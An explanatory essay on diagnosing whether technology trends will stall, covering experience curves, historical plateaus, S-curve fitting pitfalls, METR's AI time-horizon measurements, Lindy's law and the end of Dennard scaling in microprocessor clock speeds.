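# Diagnosing in Advance Whether a Technology Trend Will Stall

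## What is a technology trend, and how often does one stall?

The average farm tractor became more fuel-efficient between 1920 and 1940. The gains then stopped and had not resumed by 1970, when the data end. This example comes from *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), a list of halted trends by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence.

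A technology trend is the change over time in some measure of a technology, such as the price of a solar panel or the height of the tallest building. The trend metric is the single number an analyst extrapolates. A trend stalls when, after a long period of steady gains, the metric's rate of improvement falls to near zero and stays there, or the metric starts getting worse.

Many long-lived trends are roughly exponential, meaning that the metric improves by a constant percentage each year and makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. For a unit cost p the formula is

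p(t) = p₀ · e^(μt)

where p₀ is the cost at the start, t is the time in years and μ is the yearly rate of change, negative when the cost falls. With μ = −0.10 the cost drops by about 10% a year and halves roughly every seven years. Forecasters often call this pattern Moore's law, after Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years.

The experience curve, or Wright's law, replaces time with production. In a 1936 study of aircraft, Wright found that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If Z is cumulative production,

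p = p₀ · Z^ω

and the learning rate, the percentage saved per doubling, is 1 − 2^ω. For solar modules Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimate ω at −0.38. Each doubling therefore multiplies the price by about 0.77, a learning rate of 23%.

The two formulas coincide when cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate r, because then μ = ω·r. For solar modules, r = 0.318 and ω = −0.38, so μ = −0.121, which matches the yearly rate at which prices actually fell. A cost trend can therefore flatten over time while its learning rate stays the same, because cumulative production takes longer to double. At a learning rate of 20%, a product gets about 11% cheaper each year if its cumulative output doubles every two years, but only about 2% cheaper if doubling takes ten years.

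An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts out like an exponential, slows after an inflection point and flattens towards a ceiling, the level that the metric cannot pass with a given technology. Tankwa (2026) argues that S-curves are empirical regularities, not causal mechanisms or universal laws, and that fitting one to early data is a risky way to locate the ceiling.

### Which number stalled?

Processor clock speed stopped rising in the mid-2000s, but chips kept doing more computation each year. Clock speed is a component trend, which tracks the progress of one underlying technology. Computation per dollar is an aggregate trend, which tracks the function that technology serves, and it can continue after the older technology slows if a successor takes over. Someone who watches only the component trend will report a stall that buyers of computing hardly notice.

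The cost of wind power has not fallen as fast as the cost of turbines. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, split the cost of solar and wind electricity in more than sixty countries into its parts. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, but the rest of the investment, which includes installation and permits, has not become cheaper in almost three decades of data. As turbines become a smaller share of the total cost, the total approaches the part that isn't falling. They forecast a cost of about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and an eventual floor near $35, which a chart of turbine prices would not show. For solar, both the modules and the other investment costs have fallen by about 12% a year, and the forecast for 2050 is about $8 per megawatt-hour. So wind costs may stall while the cost of renewable electricity keeps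 falling.

Price is also an imperfect measure of progress. Farmer and Lafond (2015) point out in *How predictable is technological progress?* that the cost of making electricity cleaner and safer has raised the historical price of coal and nuclear power, and that the price per television set leaves out great improvements in quality.

The same cost data can show a technology's progress speeding up when measured against production and slowing down when measured against time. Wang, Jakhmola and colleagues, in *The paradox of faster learning and slower cost reduction as technologies mature*, compared technologies across successive phases of growth. Between the phases of accelerating deployment and steady growth, the learning rate (the cost reduction per doubling of cumulative production) rose in 10 of 17 cases, but the yearly rate of cost reduction rose in only 6 of 19. The samples are small,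 and one technology can appear several times because most cases are national series. Still, this is the direction one would expect, since cumulative production takes longer to double as growth slows.

A flat stretch may have to last more than a few years before it counts as a stall. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) uses 1.74 million product records from two electronics distributors to track the best commercially available values of 29 component specifications. Of the episodes of substantial improvement, 77.8% lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with such an improvement, the first year accounted for 79.3% of the total gain on average. Part of this pattern follows from the paper's definition, which counts only advances above about 26% and so misses slow, steady gains. But if component progress does come in bursts, a few flat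 years are normal, and an observer in the middle of them cannot yet tell whether the trend has paused or stalled.

### Six reasons for a stall

- A physical limit can set a ceiling that no design of a given kind will pass, as the Carnot limit does for the efficiency of heat engines.
- Buyers may stop paying for more of a quality once a product gives them enough of it, a state known as performance overshoot.
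- Regulation and safety requirements can add cost, or forbid the faster, larger or cheaper version.
- Missing competition weakens the reward for improvement, whether the market has one seller or only one buyer (a monopsony).
- Rising complexity can lower research productivity, the rate of improvement divided by the research effort spent to obtain it.
- Cost disease raises the relative cost of activities whose productivity grows slowly, because their wages have to rise with productivity elsewhere.

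Several of these can act on one trend. The tractor trend may have stalled because of an engineering limit, which is the obvious guess, or because falling fuel prices reduced the incentive to save fuel. AI Impacts suggests the second explanation as possible but did not test it.

### Counting plateaus

AI Impacts examined eleven data series and found 23 periods of progress and 18 plateaus. The periods of progress lasted from 5 to 78 years and averaged 20, while the plateaus lasted from 5 to 53 years and averaged 21.

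| Series | Years covered | Plateaus (start, length) |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor fuel efficiency, average | 1920–1970 | 1940, 30 years |
| Locomotive tractive effort, average | 1904–1967 | 1955, 10 years |
| Steam power plant efficiency, average | 1920–1970 | 1933, 5 years; 1943, 5 years; 1960, 10 years |
| Crewed altitude, record | 1920–2023 | 1935, 16 years; 1970, 53 years |
| Land speed, record | 1898–1997 | 1909, 12 years; 1939, 24 years; 1970, 27 years |
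| Structure height, record | 1950–2020 | 1963, 46 years |
| Superconducting temperature, record | 1910–2020 | 1988, 27 years |
| Particle accelerator energy, record | 1930–2010 | 1935, 5 years; 1960, 20 years (slowdowns only) |
| Light intensity, record | 1936–2010 | 1943, 17 years; 1976, 19 years |
| Fibre-optic bandwidth times distance, record | 1975–2000 | 1985, 5 years |
| Bridge span, record | 1900–2020 | 1937, 45 years |

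Taken at face value, 23 periods averaging 20 years add up to about 460 years of progress with 18 interruptions, or about one every 25 years. That would mean a healthy trend has around a 4% chance of stopping in any given year.

I would not lean on that number, and neither should anyone planning an investment.

The list's primary author, Jeffrey Heninger, looked for visible changes in the plotted data and did no statistical analysis, so another reader could draw the boundaries elsewhere. In two of the 18 plateaus, growth in accelerator energy slowed but did not stop. Seven of the 18 began between 1935 and 1943, and AI Impacts notes that the Second World War redirected research, so these are hardly independent events.

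The choice of series matters more. AI Impacts was collecting examples of progress stopping, and all eleven series contain at least one plateau or slowdown, so the list can't be used to estimate how many trends have none. The series come from Devendra Sahal's 1981 book *Patterns of Technological Innovation* and an earlier AI Impacts investigation of discontinuous progress. A series with a sudden jump is more likely than most to be flat before or after it. Eight of the eleven also track records, which never fall and stay flat whenever nobody tries to beat them.

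The list is better evidence of what happens after a plateau. Progress resumed within the series after at least 13 of the 18 plateaus, sometimes decades later. Bridge spans began to grow again after 45 years, and structure heights after 46. Many of these plateaus were therefore temporary, but a 45-year pause is still a stall for anyone who was counting on the trend.

### Forecasting as if the trend will hold

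Farmer and Lafond asked how wrong a forecaster would have been by always assuming that a trend would continue. They used hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date with only the data available then and comparing the forecasts with what happened. They did this for the unit costs of 53 technologies, including transistors and beer.

Their model is a geometric random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then

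y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

where μ is the drift, the average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. An ordinary trend line treats a bad year as a temporary departure from the line. In a random walk the cost continues from wherever the bad year left it, so shocks accumulate. The forecast itself could hardly be simpler: take the average yearly change over the last m years and extend it from today's cost.

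The expected squared error τ years ahead, in units of the estimated yearly variance, is

(m−1)/(m−3) · (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from accumulated shocks. The τ²/m term comes from estimating the drift with only m observations, and it becomes the larger of the two once the forecast horizon is longer than the period the data cover. Farmer and Lafond mostly used m = 5, which gives an expected squared error of 2.4 one year ahead, 20 at five years and 200 at twenty.

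Across 6,391 forecasts at horizons of up to twenty years, the errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large, seemingly because the shocks are correlated, so that an unusually good or bad year tends to precede another. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the observed ones well. They acknowledge several clear structural breaks in the data, points where a trend changes, but conclude that these are not large or common enough to prevent extrapolation from working. At longer horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast. This bias was not significant up to eleven years, and there is some evidence of it beyond that, where the data are sparse.

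Their worked example is the solar module, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. From 33 years of data, they estimated a drift of −0.10, a yearly noise of 0.15, and about a 5% chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. For 2023, the same formula gives a median of about $0.30 in 2013 dollars, a one-standard-deviation range of roughly $0.15 to $0.62, and about a one in twelve chance that prices would not have fallen.

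Baumgärtner and Farmer put the actual module cost in 2023 at $260 per kilowatt in 2020 dollars, or about $0.23 per watt in 2013 dollars. Prices fell by about 12% a year, a little faster than forecast and well inside the forecast's range. The forecast was a real success, since Farmer and Lafond published it before most of the decline took place. But it covers only one technology, and its range spans a factor of four at one standard deviation, so prices could have fallen much more slowly and still stayed within it.

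### Why a cost database may hold few stalls

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement, which left the 53. Nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, was among those dropped. The test was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but it could also exclude a technology that improved for a while and then stalled for a long time.

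Thirty-nine of the remaining 53 are chemicals. Many of those series come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, the year before the first oil shock, so the data don't include later costs. Most series have only 15 or 20 yearly points, about the length of an average period of progress in the AI Impacts list, so few are long enough to contain both a long rise and a long plateau.

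Lafond and colleagues, who tested Wright's law on 51 technologies from nearly the same database, give a further reason. They warn of a strong sample bias because the series come from the published literature on experience curves, and researchers seldom plot one for a product that is not getting cheaper.

AI Impacts used a sample that overrepresents stalls, while Farmer and Lafond used one that underrepresents them. The true frequency of stalls is probably between the frequencies in these two samples, and neither source can narrow that range much further.

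The hindcasts with Wright's law did only slightly better than those with a plain exponential, even though Lafond and colleagues gave the model the true future production, which no real forecaster has. Cumulative production in most of these series grows so smoothly that it adds little information beyond the date. The two laws give different forecasts when production growth slows, which is when a stall is most likely to matter. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all useful energy by around 2036, so deployment has to slow before then. Under Wright's law, plausible scenarios of slower deployment raise their median forecast of solar cost in 2050 from $8 to between $12 and $15 per megawatt-hour.

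### Trends that steepen

A trend can also speed up. Wei, Smith and Sohn (2017), in *Non-constant learning rates in retrospective experience curve analyses*, fitted experience curves in straight segments, each with its own slope, to six energy technologies: two kinds of lighting ballast, two kinds of fluorescent lighting, stationary fuel cells and residential solar installations. In five of the six, the curve bent downward, as costs began to fall faster with each doubling of cumulative production. They link each bend, at least in part, to government deployment programmes such as efficiency standards and subsidies.

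An earlier laboratory version of the study, *Non-Constant Learning Rates in Retrospective Experience Curve Analyses*, reported a proportion of five of eight. All five are among the six in the published paper, so the two technologies dropped before publication had no downward bend. The researchers also chose technologies with a known history of government programmes, so the study is weak evidence of how often trends steepen in general. It does show that a constant slope is an assumption, and that the resulting error can run in either direction.

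The cost of wind power rose for several years and then fell quickly. *New study refocuses learning curve analysis on LCOE* (Bolinger, Wiser and O'Shaughnessy, 2022) tracked the levelised cost of electricity, the average cost per unit over a plant's lifetime, for most large wind and solar plants in the United States, after removing influences such as interest rates and steel prices. Wind's learning rate was 15% over the full period. It was negative between about 2006 and 2010, when costs rose as capacity grew, and 40–45% from 2010 to 2020. In 2010, after four years of rising costs, an analyst could reasonably have argued that wind had stalled. Bolinger and colleagues suspect that costs later fell so fast partly as a correction of the earlier rise. They could not tell how long the faster rate would last, so they based their projections on the full-period rate.

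## Can the curve itself show that it is about to bend?

The logistic curve, the most common S-curve, has the formula

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate and t₀ is the inflection point, at which y equals half of L. Long before t₀ the curve is almost the same as the exponential E = L·e^(k(t − t₀)). Dividing the curve by that exponential gives

y / E = 1 − y/L

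The curve falls below its early exponential by the fraction y/L, so the gap is 1% at 1% of the ceiling and only 10% at 10%. The growth rate falls by the same fraction, from k to k(1 − y/L).

Suppose a metric doubles every year at first, and each measurement of it has an error of about 20%.

| Years from inflection | Actual level (% of ceiling) | Early exponential (% of ceiling) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
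| −4 | 6 | 6 | 6% |
| −3 | 11 | 12.5 | 11% |
| −2 | 20 | 25 | 20% |
| −1 | 33 | 50 | 33% |
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 50% |

The gap between the curve and its early exponential trend grows as large as the measurement error at 20% of the ceiling, two years before the inflection point. By then the doubling time has lengthened only from 12 months to 15. The warning would probably come later still, because the analyst has to estimate that trend from the same noisy points. Many independent measurements would help. If the measurements are off by a factor of two, the gap doesn't reach the size of the error until the inflection point.

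Three exact measurements would be enough to calculate L, k and t₀, but only if the curve is a logistic. A more general S-curve has a relative growth rate of k(1 − (y/L)^β), and the logistic is the case β = 1. If β = 4, this rate has fallen by only 6% when the metric is halfway to its ceiling, so the early data show almost no sign of the limit. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) compared 120 historical series of growth in technology use and found that β of about 2/3 fitted best. With that value, the rate has already fallen by about 22% at a tenth of the ceiling, a somewhat earlier warning than the logistic gives. But these series track how widely technologies spread, and a performance metric such as clock speed need not follow the same shape.

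### Fitting a ceiling to early data

Wagenvoort also simulated 10,000 S-curves with known ceilings and about 10% noise, and fitted a logistic to the early part of each. When the data stopped at 5% of the true ceiling, the median fitted ceiling was 0.4 times the true one, even with a method designed for that kind of noise. Non-linear least squares, a standard method that doesn't suit that kind of noise, gave a median of 0.7, but the middle half of its estimates ran from 0.2 to 20 times the true value. The estimates stayed too low until the data covered 30–40% of the curve.

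Estimates of the early growth rate, by contrast, were about right throughout. A curve with a low ceiling and an early bend fits the early points almost as well as one with a high ceiling and a late bend, so the early data determine the growth rate but barely constrain the ceiling. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem. Wagenvoort offers a correction for the downward bias, but the forecaster must know what kind of noise the data contain to use it.

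Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis measured the uncertainty of fitted ceilings in 1994, using some 35,000 fits to simulated data. Modis's *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* describes the resulting tables, which give the error for different amounts of noise and lengths of history. His *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) quotes one entry: if the data cover about half of the fitted curve and each point is uncertain by 10%, the ceiling is uncertain by 20%, at 95% confidence. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but a curve that is half complete has already reached its inflection point. The entry also refers to half of the *fitted* curve, and since fits tend to put the ceiling too low, a trend that looks half finished may have much further to go.

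To allow for this bias, Modis fits each series several times with different weights and keeps the highest ceiling that seems reasonable. His forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later, though he points out that this was within the margin of error in his tables.

The same difficulty appears in real adoption data. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) refits a logistic curve to home solar installations while progressively removing the most recent months. The estimates settle only once the data run past the peak. Epidemics add another problem, because a new wave can start where the first curve flattened. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, shows American COVID-19 infections between March and July 2020 as two successive logistic steps. A perfect fit to the first step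 would have given a ceiling that lasted only a few months.

A column in Communications of the ACM nevertheless recommends using a fitted S-curve as a navigator's "sextant" to locate inflection and saturation points. It concedes that most forecasters who use such models allow a window of five to twenty years for the disruption they predict.

*Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) tested whether S-curves forecast better than ARIMA, a standard statistical model that has no ceiling and predicts a series from its own recent values and errors. The data were monthly counts of new papers in 148 research fields. Each method was fitted to the first third or the first two-thirds of a series and used to predict the next three years. The median error was 36.3% for S-curves and 38.2% for ARIMA, so the choice made little difference on a typical series, but the mean error was 985%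 for S-curves and 50% for ARIMA.

A few very bad forecasts caused that difference. In young fields where rapid growth had not begun, the S-curve fit still had to include a growth phase, and the fitting procedure placed it just after the last data point. These forecasts were far too high, while Wagenvoort's simulated ceilings were usually too low, so no single adjustment would fix S-curve forecasts. ARIMA sometimes predicted accelerating growth where growth was already slowing, but Glavackij and colleagues still recommend it over the S-curve. Their evidence concerns paper counts, which are a loose proxy for how well a technology performs.

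### A sigmoid fitted to AI time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon. This is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In its first report on time horizons, in March 2025, METR found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint dated 9 February 2026, argued that METR's data support a plateau about as well. They took the 15 models that METR classed as state of the art at release, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted

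h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

where h is the horizon, d the release date, σ the logistic function and γ the ceiling. (A sigmoid is another name for an S-curve.) The fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint. Its mean squared error was 27.37, against 339.93 for METR's exponential. In METR's unit, minutes, these are typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes.

That comparison favours the sigmoid because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise squared error in minutes, while METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon. Measured in minutes, errors on GPT-4's horizon of about five minutes barely affect the fit compared with errors on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173. The eight models (of 15) released in September 2024 or later therefore largely determine the sigmoid's three free parameters.

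Their second model multiplies the ability of the base model by the gain from training models to reason step by step, and gives each its own sigmoid. The idea is that reasoning kept the total rising after base models levelled off, since a product of staggered sigmoids can look exponential until the last one bends. The fit put the inflection points at 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning, with a mean squared error of 203.69. The resulting curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and flattens afterwards. The simple sigmoid, fitted to the same 15 AI models, had growth slowing from June 2025, while the two-part model had reasoning gains speeding up for another year.

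Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They evaluated every model on the data used to fit it, and they acknowledge that the comparison of errors is unfair and that they had too few models for a proper test. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they aim to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. In the abstract, however, they make the stronger claim that the data do "not support exponential growth, even in shorter-term horizons".

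The preprint barely discusses the ceiling, but it can be calculated, because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. The table of estimates that METR (2026) published in January gives 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 for Grok 4, released that July. At the inflection point on 6 June, the curve should therefore have been at a little over 100 minutes, which implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. GPT-5's 138 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 would then be about 67% and 84% of the maximum.

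METR had already measured a model above that level. It added Claude Opus 4.5 to its running log of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint. The estimate was 289 minutes on the set of tasks that Ge and colleagues used, but their list of models does not include Opus 4.5. This estimate alone did not refute the fit, since METR's confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

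The next result was harder to reconcile with the preprint's implied ceiling. On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. After a later correction, METR puts the model's horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, about three and a half times that ceiling.

Part of the difference comes from a new set of tasks, which raised the estimates for o3 by 29% and for GPT-5 by 55%. Raising the ceiling by 55% gives a little over five hours. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) says that the uncertainty is often a factor of two in either direction. It adds that leaving out the publicly available tasks would lower the Opus 4.6 figure to 7 hours 11 minutes, which is still above the adjusted ceiling.

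The seven-month exponential that Ge and colleagues were criticising would also have missed. Extended from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to February 2026, it gives about four hours, or six with the same adjustment for the new tasks. Opus 4.6 was well above the trend, though within METR's factor of two after that adjustment.

METR declines to fit a logistic because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because a fit to the left side of the curve can turn small differences in the data into "wildly different asymptotes". The second reason is sound, and the simulations above support it. The first is weaker, since a logistic at 10% of its ceiling would show no visible slowing. The data in early 2026 could neither establish a ceiling nor rule one out.

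The first published warning in this case dates from February 2026, and no stall had followed by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), by METR staff, reports that gains remain fast but are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's reporting, the updated plot still shows exponential improvement on some capabilities, while models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment.

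In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam disputes what METR's chart measures. He reports that the length of real research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI, at an 80% success rate, grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart imply. Slower growth on a different metric is a reason to ask which metric an AI forecast should extrapolate, but it would not validate the fitted ceiling.

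### Forecasts that solar growth would level off

Official energy forecasters made a similar mistake about solar power year after year. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a chart by A. E. Hoekstra that compares successive editions of the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* with actual solar additions. Each edition projected that additions would level off at about that year's rate, but they kept growing. Alexander finds the same pattern in United Nations projections of birth rates, which repeatedly predicted that the decline would ease. In South Korea, the decline may finally have eased.

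Solar forecasts went wrong even without curve fitting. Wagenvoort reviews a wider set of energy scenarios, whose figures for solar were often 10 to 20 times too low, and traces part of the error to assumptions built into the models. Some of these assumptions limited how fast a technology could grow. Nearly all the major models also assumed a limit on cost reductions, with solar plants still costing around €1 per watt or more in 2050, although the average in 2019 was already €0.995.

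The forecasters have a partial defence, because many of these scenarios describe what would happen under stated policies and carry no probabilities. Planners used them as forecasts anyway. Solar growth also has to slow at some point, since Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that solar and wind would supply all useful energy by around 2036 if they kept growing at current rates. That limit comes from the size of the world's energy demand, which can't be read from the deployment curve.

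A forecast that accounts for uncertainty is much less definite. Wagenvoort's statistical model, based on his 120 historical series, gives a median of about 80 petawatt-hours of solar electricity a year in 2050, with a 90% range from 13 to 470, a 36-fold difference.

### Will an unexplained trend last as long again?

A forecaster who can't infer the ceiling from the curve still needs a default. Alexander proposes Lindy's law, the rule that a process of unknown cause will continue for about as long as it already has. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes it seven years old in 2026, and calculates a 22% chance that it will end within the next two years.

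The number follows from one assumption, that the observer arrives at a random moment in the trend's life. If a trend has lasted a years so far, the chance that its total life exceeds T years is then

P(life > T) = a / T, for T ≥ a

which is a Pareto distribution with exponent 1. With a = 7 and T = 9, the chance that it ends first is 1 − 7/9 = 2/9, or 22%. The chance reaches one half at T = 14, so the median trend lasts another seven years.

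Alexander also says the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", which is a different claim because with exponent 1 the average remaining life is infinite. An average of seven more years requires an exponent of 2, which makes the chance of an end within two years 1 − (7/9)², or about 40%. He admits he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI.

The answer also depends heavily on when the trend began, which the rule can't determine. If AI progress since 2019 is one trend, the rule gives 22%. If the relevant trend is the faster growth in time horizons that METR measures from 2024, it was about two years old in early 2026 and the rule gives 50%. If Ge and colleagues are right that training for reasoning began a new curve in September 2024, the figure is higher still.

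The random-moment assumption is doubtful too, because people tend to ask whether a trend will end once it has become famous or expensive, which is not a random moment in its life. Under Lindy's law, the yearly risk of stopping falls as a trend ages, but a trend that is using up a finite quantity, such as the remaining width of a wire or the land left to plant, should become more likely to stop each year. This matters a great deal for a steady exponential, because lasting as long again means repeating every doubling so far. If time horizons kept doubling every 196 days for seven more years, they would grow from Opus 4.6's twelve hours to about 100,000 hours, or roughly fifty years of one person's full-time work. That may happen, but Lindy's law can't be good evidence for it, because it doesn't take the metric into account.

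Another possible default is to assume that the risk of a stall is the same every year. The AI Impacts list implies a risk of about 4% a year, or about 8% over two years, though it probably overstates how often trends stop. The three defaults put the chance of a stall within two years at 8%, 22% and 40%. Nobody has tested Lindy's law on a fair sample of technology trends to find out which is closest.

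Alexander means the rule only for cases of real ignorance, and he says the best way to predict a trend's end is to understand the process behind it. His example is the airspeed record, where an engineer could have worked out the maximum speed of a ramjet and an economist could have predicted that no country would pay to go beyond it.

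## When does a physical limit stop a trend?

The clock speed of Intel's leading microprocessors rose about 50-fold in the 1990s. Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor completes each second, and buyers used it as a rough measure of how fast a computer was. In November 2004 Intel introduced a Pentium 4 that ran at 3.8 gigahertz (GHz), or 3.8 billion cycles a second. The first Intel PC processor with a base speed of 4.0 GHz arrived in June 2014, according to Semiconductor Engineering (2014). Its clock speed was only about 5% higher than that of the Pentium 4 released almost ten years earlier.

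Engineers had described the physics behind the stall in clock speed thirty years before it happened, so clock speed is a good test of the advice to study the process behind a curve.

### Dennard scaling

A transistor uses power mainly when it switches, because each switch charges or discharges a tiny capacitor. The power is roughly

P = C · V² · f

where C is the capacitance, V the supply voltage and f the frequency. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of the transistor by a factor k and lower the voltage by the same factor. Capacitance is proportional to the area of the transistor's gate divided by the thickness of the insulation beneath it, so it falls to C/k. A smaller transistor also switches k times faster. The new power is

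(C/k) · (V/k)² · (k·f) = P/k²

The same area of silicon now holds k² times as many transistors, each using 1/k² of the power, so the power density (power per unit of area) stays constant. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM, who set out the rules with his co-authors in 1974. It let chipmakers pack in more and faster transistors without producing more heat per square centimetre.

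If the voltage stays fixed, the new power is

(C/k) · V² · (k·f) = P

If the voltage stays fixed as transistors shrink by a factor of k, each transistor uses as much power as before, and k² times as many fit into the same area, so power density grows by k². Chipmakers usually shrank dimensions by about 30% per generation, which makes k about 1.4, so power density roughly doubles each generation.

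Real chips followed the rule only loosely. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) traces microprocessor voltage over two decades. Voltage stayed at 5 volts until the mid-1990s, then fell in step with transistor size, and almost stopped falling at the 130-nanometre generation. Frequency roughly doubled each generation instead of rising by a factor of 1.4, because designers also split the processor's work into shorter steps, with fewer switching delays in each cycle. Doubling the frequency multiplies power density by 2/1.4, or about 1.4, even when the voltage falls on schedule. Over the whole period, power density rose about 30-fold.

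### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. To keep a transistor fast at a lower supply voltage, engineers have to lower the threshold too. But some current, called subthreshold leakage, flows even when the gate voltage is below the threshold, and it grows exponentially as the threshold comes down. Lowering the threshold by 80 to 100 millivolts makes the leakage about ten times larger. This rate depends on the thermal voltage kT/q (k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature and q the charge of an electron), which doesn't depend on the transistor's size.

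In *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling* (1999), Shekhar Borkar, who directed Intel's Circuit Research Laboratory, calculated what this would do to future chips. He assumed that the threshold would start at 450 millivolts and fall by 15% per generation, which would make the leakage five times larger for the same width of transistor. Chips would also contain about 50% more total transistor width, so each generation their leakage current would grow 7.5 times and their leakage power about five times. After three generations, leakage power would be about 125 times larger, while the power spent on useful switching would stay constant under Dennard scaling.

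Lowering a transistor's threshold voltage increases leakage, so how far to lower it is a trade-off. Horowitz and colleagues show that each supply voltage has one threshold that minimises total energy, and that leakage at this optimum is about 30% of switching power. In their calculation for a simple 90-nanometre circuit, extra performance takes about 60 times as much energy at 1 volt as at 0.55 volts. Faster clocks were still physically possible, and some of IBM's server processors ran at about 5 GHz. By 2007, however, the industry had settled on a maximum of about 120 watts for a typical processor, because of packaging and cooling costs and the effect of heat on reliability.

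Electrons can also leak through the insulation under the gate by quantum tunnelling. According to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law*, this leakage becomes serious once the insulation is fewer than seven atoms thick. In 2007 chipmakers began to solve this problem by replacing the old insulator with a "high-κ" material such as hafnium oxide, which gives the same capacitance in a thicker layer that lets fewer electrons through.

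### Thirty years of warnings

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues gave the first warning in the paper that set out the scaling rule, *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974). They noted that subthreshold behaviour "does not scale as desired". They were worried mostly about memory chips, which lose their data as charge leaks away.

Davari, Dennard and Ghavam Shahidi (1995) looked ten years ahead and compared two ways of lowering the voltage. The faster option would quadruple power density, while the low-power option stayed close to Dennard's rule. They warned that lower threshold voltages would substantially raise standby power and that designers would have to give up some performance or change their methods. They expected leakage to remain manageable until about 2004, the year clock speeds stalled.

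Borkar's 1999 paper projected that, if trends continued, a leading processor's power would rise from 100 watts in 1999 to about 2,000 in 2010, or to about 10,000 if the voltage stopped falling. Chips had already passed the power density of a kitchen hot plate. He recommended smaller chips and further cuts in voltage. He had identified the right limit. Chips did stop growing, but the leakage current he had described kept the voltage from falling much further.

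The semiconductor industry's joint roadmap used red table cells to mark requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet in manufacturing. The 1999 edition warned that a "Red Brick Wall" of these cells could block further shrinking of transistors by 2005. The 2001 edition, the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2001), brought that date forward to as early as 2003.

Engineers had reasons to discount this. Semiconductor Digest pointed out that earlier editions had contained red cells too, and Kahng (2002) also defined a red brick as something that requires billions of dollars in research and development. The industry spent the money and kept shrinking transistors, helped by new ways of extending optical lithography. Intel made its 2014 processor on a 22-nanometre process, far below the 100 nanometres where the wall was supposed to stand. The Red Brick Wall was a false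 alarm about transistor size. Clock speed did stall at about the predicted time, but a reader of the warning would have been watching transistor size instead.

### The 30-gigahertz forecast

In February 2001 Patrick Gelsinger, an Intel executive, told a conference of chip designers that "business as usual" was no longer possible because of power consumption. His paper, *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (Gelsinger, 2001), extended the existing trends in transistor count, chip size, voltage and frequency to 2008 and found that the resulting power would be too large for any practical use. He proposed several processors on one chip, special-purpose circuits and more on-chip memory. He ended by forecasting that the microprocessor of 2010 would have a billion transistors, run at 20 to 30 GHz and perform more than a trillion operations per second.

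Intel's Core i7-980X, a top desktop processor of 2010, makes a fair comparison.

| Forecast for 2010 | Core i7-980X | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion transistors | 1.17 billion | About right |
| 20–30 GHz | 3.33 GHz | 6 to 9 times too high |
| Over 1 trillion operations per second | About 0.16 trillion | About 6 times too high |

Gelsinger didn't define an operation, so the last row uses a generous reading and counts peak single-precision arithmetic. The chip had six cores, each able to do eight such operations per cycle, for a total of 48. At 20 GHz it would have reached 0.96 trillion operations per second. On this reading, the parallel hardware arrived much as he had expected, and the third forecast missed because the second did.

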